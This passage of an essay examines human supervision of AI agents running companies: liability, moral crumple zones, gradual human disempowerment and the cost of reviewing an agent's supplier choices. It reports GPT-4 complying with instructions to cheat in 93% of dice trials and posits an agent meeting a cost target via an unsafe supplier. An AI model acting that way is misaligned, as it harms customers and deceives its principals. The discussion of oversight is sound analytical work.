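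When people instead wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. In another experiment, on reporting income for tax, their instructions to machines were slightly more dishonest. Machines and humans differed more in how often they obeyed. When told to cheat fully at dice, the AI model GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%, although the humans earned a bonus for complying. In the tax experiment, the figures were 61% and 26%.

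The experiments used old models and tiny stakes, and newer models may refuse more often. Adding a rule against the specific kind of cheating at the end of the instructions also greatly reduced it. Even so, the experiments point to a weakness in relying on a human owner. Telling an AI agent to "cut ingredient costs by 10%" is much like turning the dial. An owner who would never personally buy from an uncertified supplier might give that instruction and not ask how the agent met the target. In an ordinary company, a human buyer might have refused to use that supplier.

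### Blame without control

A company can also appoint a human supervisor mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

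Air France Flight 447 is one of her examples. In 2009 its speed sensors iced over above the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Describing the crash as pilot error leaves out the role of automation, which had left the pilots with less practice and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

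Argentina's company bill could produce the same result. The Next Web reports that a human representative must sign whatever legally needs a person's signature, but the bill's supporters want AI agents to make the decisions. If a court later treated the signature as proof of control, the representative would take the blame for the AI agents' decisions.

Supporters of personal liability reply that it gives the human a reason to demand control. Someone who could be fined for an AI agent's purchases will want to test the agent, limit its authority and be able to switch it off, and can turn down the job if they are denied that control. The British rule on reasonable steps encourages this, because a manager who took such steps has a defence even if the steps failed.

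The reply is convincing for executives, who can bargain, but much less so for junior staff. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee behind the wheel was looking at her phone. Accident investigators blamed her inattention, but also faulted Uber for having no adequate way to deal with complacent operators. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She presumably knew she was responsible for watching the road, but that did not keep her attentive in a car that nearly always drove itself.

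Liability is more useful when it falls on people higher in a company, because they decide how much an AI agent may do, how many requests a supervisor reviews and how long the supervisor has for each. The supervisor usually can't change these things. A fair rule would punish a supervisor only if they could have noticed the problem in time and had the authority to stop it. If the company never gave them that chance, the company and the executive who set up the job would be liable instead.

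### Keeping title while losing influence

Even if supervision works in each company, humans might lose control of the economy as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that this could happen without any AI system rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied. Competition drives the change, and when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to shape the laws that would have restrained them.

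Owning a company gives limited protection against losing control of it to AI. Suppose one food company has a human approve every supplier, while its rival lets an AI agent choose suppliers within seconds and can therefore charge less. Unless the rival loses customers or has to pay damages over its mistakes, the careful company will lose business until it also lets an agent decide. Its owner still holds all the shares and can legally overrule the agent at any time, but would lose money by doing so. Over the years, the owner may also lose the knowledge needed to tell which decisions should change.

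*How to Count AIs* addresses this worry as an objection to the A-corp. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect AI to become a growing part of the economy regardless of the law, and without A-corps the returns may go to the few companies that develop the technology. With A-corps, they argue, the state could tax the wealth these entities hold and give it to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone as a basic income. They add that taxing AI agents may distort the economy less than taxing people, who work less when a tax makes leisure more attractive.

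The proposed safeguard against other kinds of lost influence is political. Humans would keep the vote and could use it to ban AI from critical sectors or to let an A-corp grow only if it has a record of being trustworthy. They could also require developers to train models in different ways, so that the AI systems running the economy do not all share the same goals.

This is a good answer to the worry about inequality, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that votes would keep their influence. Governments respond to those who fund them. Delaware's officials are keen to attract AI-run companies partly because the state depends on company taxes and fees. If A-corps paid most of a country's taxes, its legislators would be wary of measures that might drive these companies elsewhere.

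There is also some evidence for the opposite view, that people can keep power after the economy stops needing their labour, at least while other people still run the government. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly do no paid work, yet they have a great deal of political influence because they vote in large numbers. Neither argument settles what would happen if AI systems did most of the governing as well, and no country has been in that position. Requiring a human name on the share register is therefore not enough. Company law would also have to set minimum standards of supervision that bind every competitor, so that careless owners cannot undercut careful ones.

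### The food company's missing check

Suppose the food company places 10,000 orders a year, 40 of them with new suppliers, and pays an experienced buyer $60 an hour. If the usual supplier charged $12,000 for a delivery and the new one $9,000, requiring human approval for orders above $10,000 would not have stopped the switch, because a human would have reviewed the safe orders from the usual supplier but not the dangerous one from the new supplier.

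Requiring the buyer's approval for every new supplier would have had a better chance of working. At three hours each, 40 reviews would cost $7,200 a year. Rejecting the dangerous supplier would have avoided $500,000 in expected harm and given up $100,000 in savings, a net benefit of $400,000 to the company and its customers together. Even if the buyer caught such a supplier only 13.6% of the time, the rate for Anthropic's testers, the reviews would have had an expected benefit of $54,400 before their cost.

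Reviewing a large share of ordinary orders would cost more, and it would probably work less well because the buyer would have approved a long run of harmless orders before reaching the one that mattered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of two AI systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At those rates the buyer would check 2,960 or 3,920 orders a year, which would cost about $17,800 or $23,500 if each took six minutes.

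The owner might have approved the switch anyway. Because the company could lose only $1 million, it stood to gain on average, so an owner who cared only about money would have said yes. A human approver helps here only if they care about the customers or fear prosecution. Köbis and colleagues found that people were far more honest when they had to act themselves, which suggests asking the owner to sign a page that states the risk instead of letting them set a savings target.

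A named executive who could be fined for bad purchases would have had a strong reason to introduce the rule on new suppliers, and $7,200 a year is a small price for a defence. They would not have had to examine the order personally. The company would probably have to pay the executive more for taking the risk.

A weekly list of new suppliers, drawn from the purchasing log, would have taken the least effort. With 40 new suppliers a year, most lists would have had one name or none, and checking them would have taken a few minutes. If the ingredient took ten days to arrive, somebody reading the list could have cancelled the order. An annual audit would have found the same entry months after the customers fell ill.

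Someone with the power to stop the company would have acted too late to prevent the first illnesses, but could have kept later batches out of the shops. The company would have lost some sales during the stoppage, and possibly more if nobody there still knew how to order ingredients without the AI agent.
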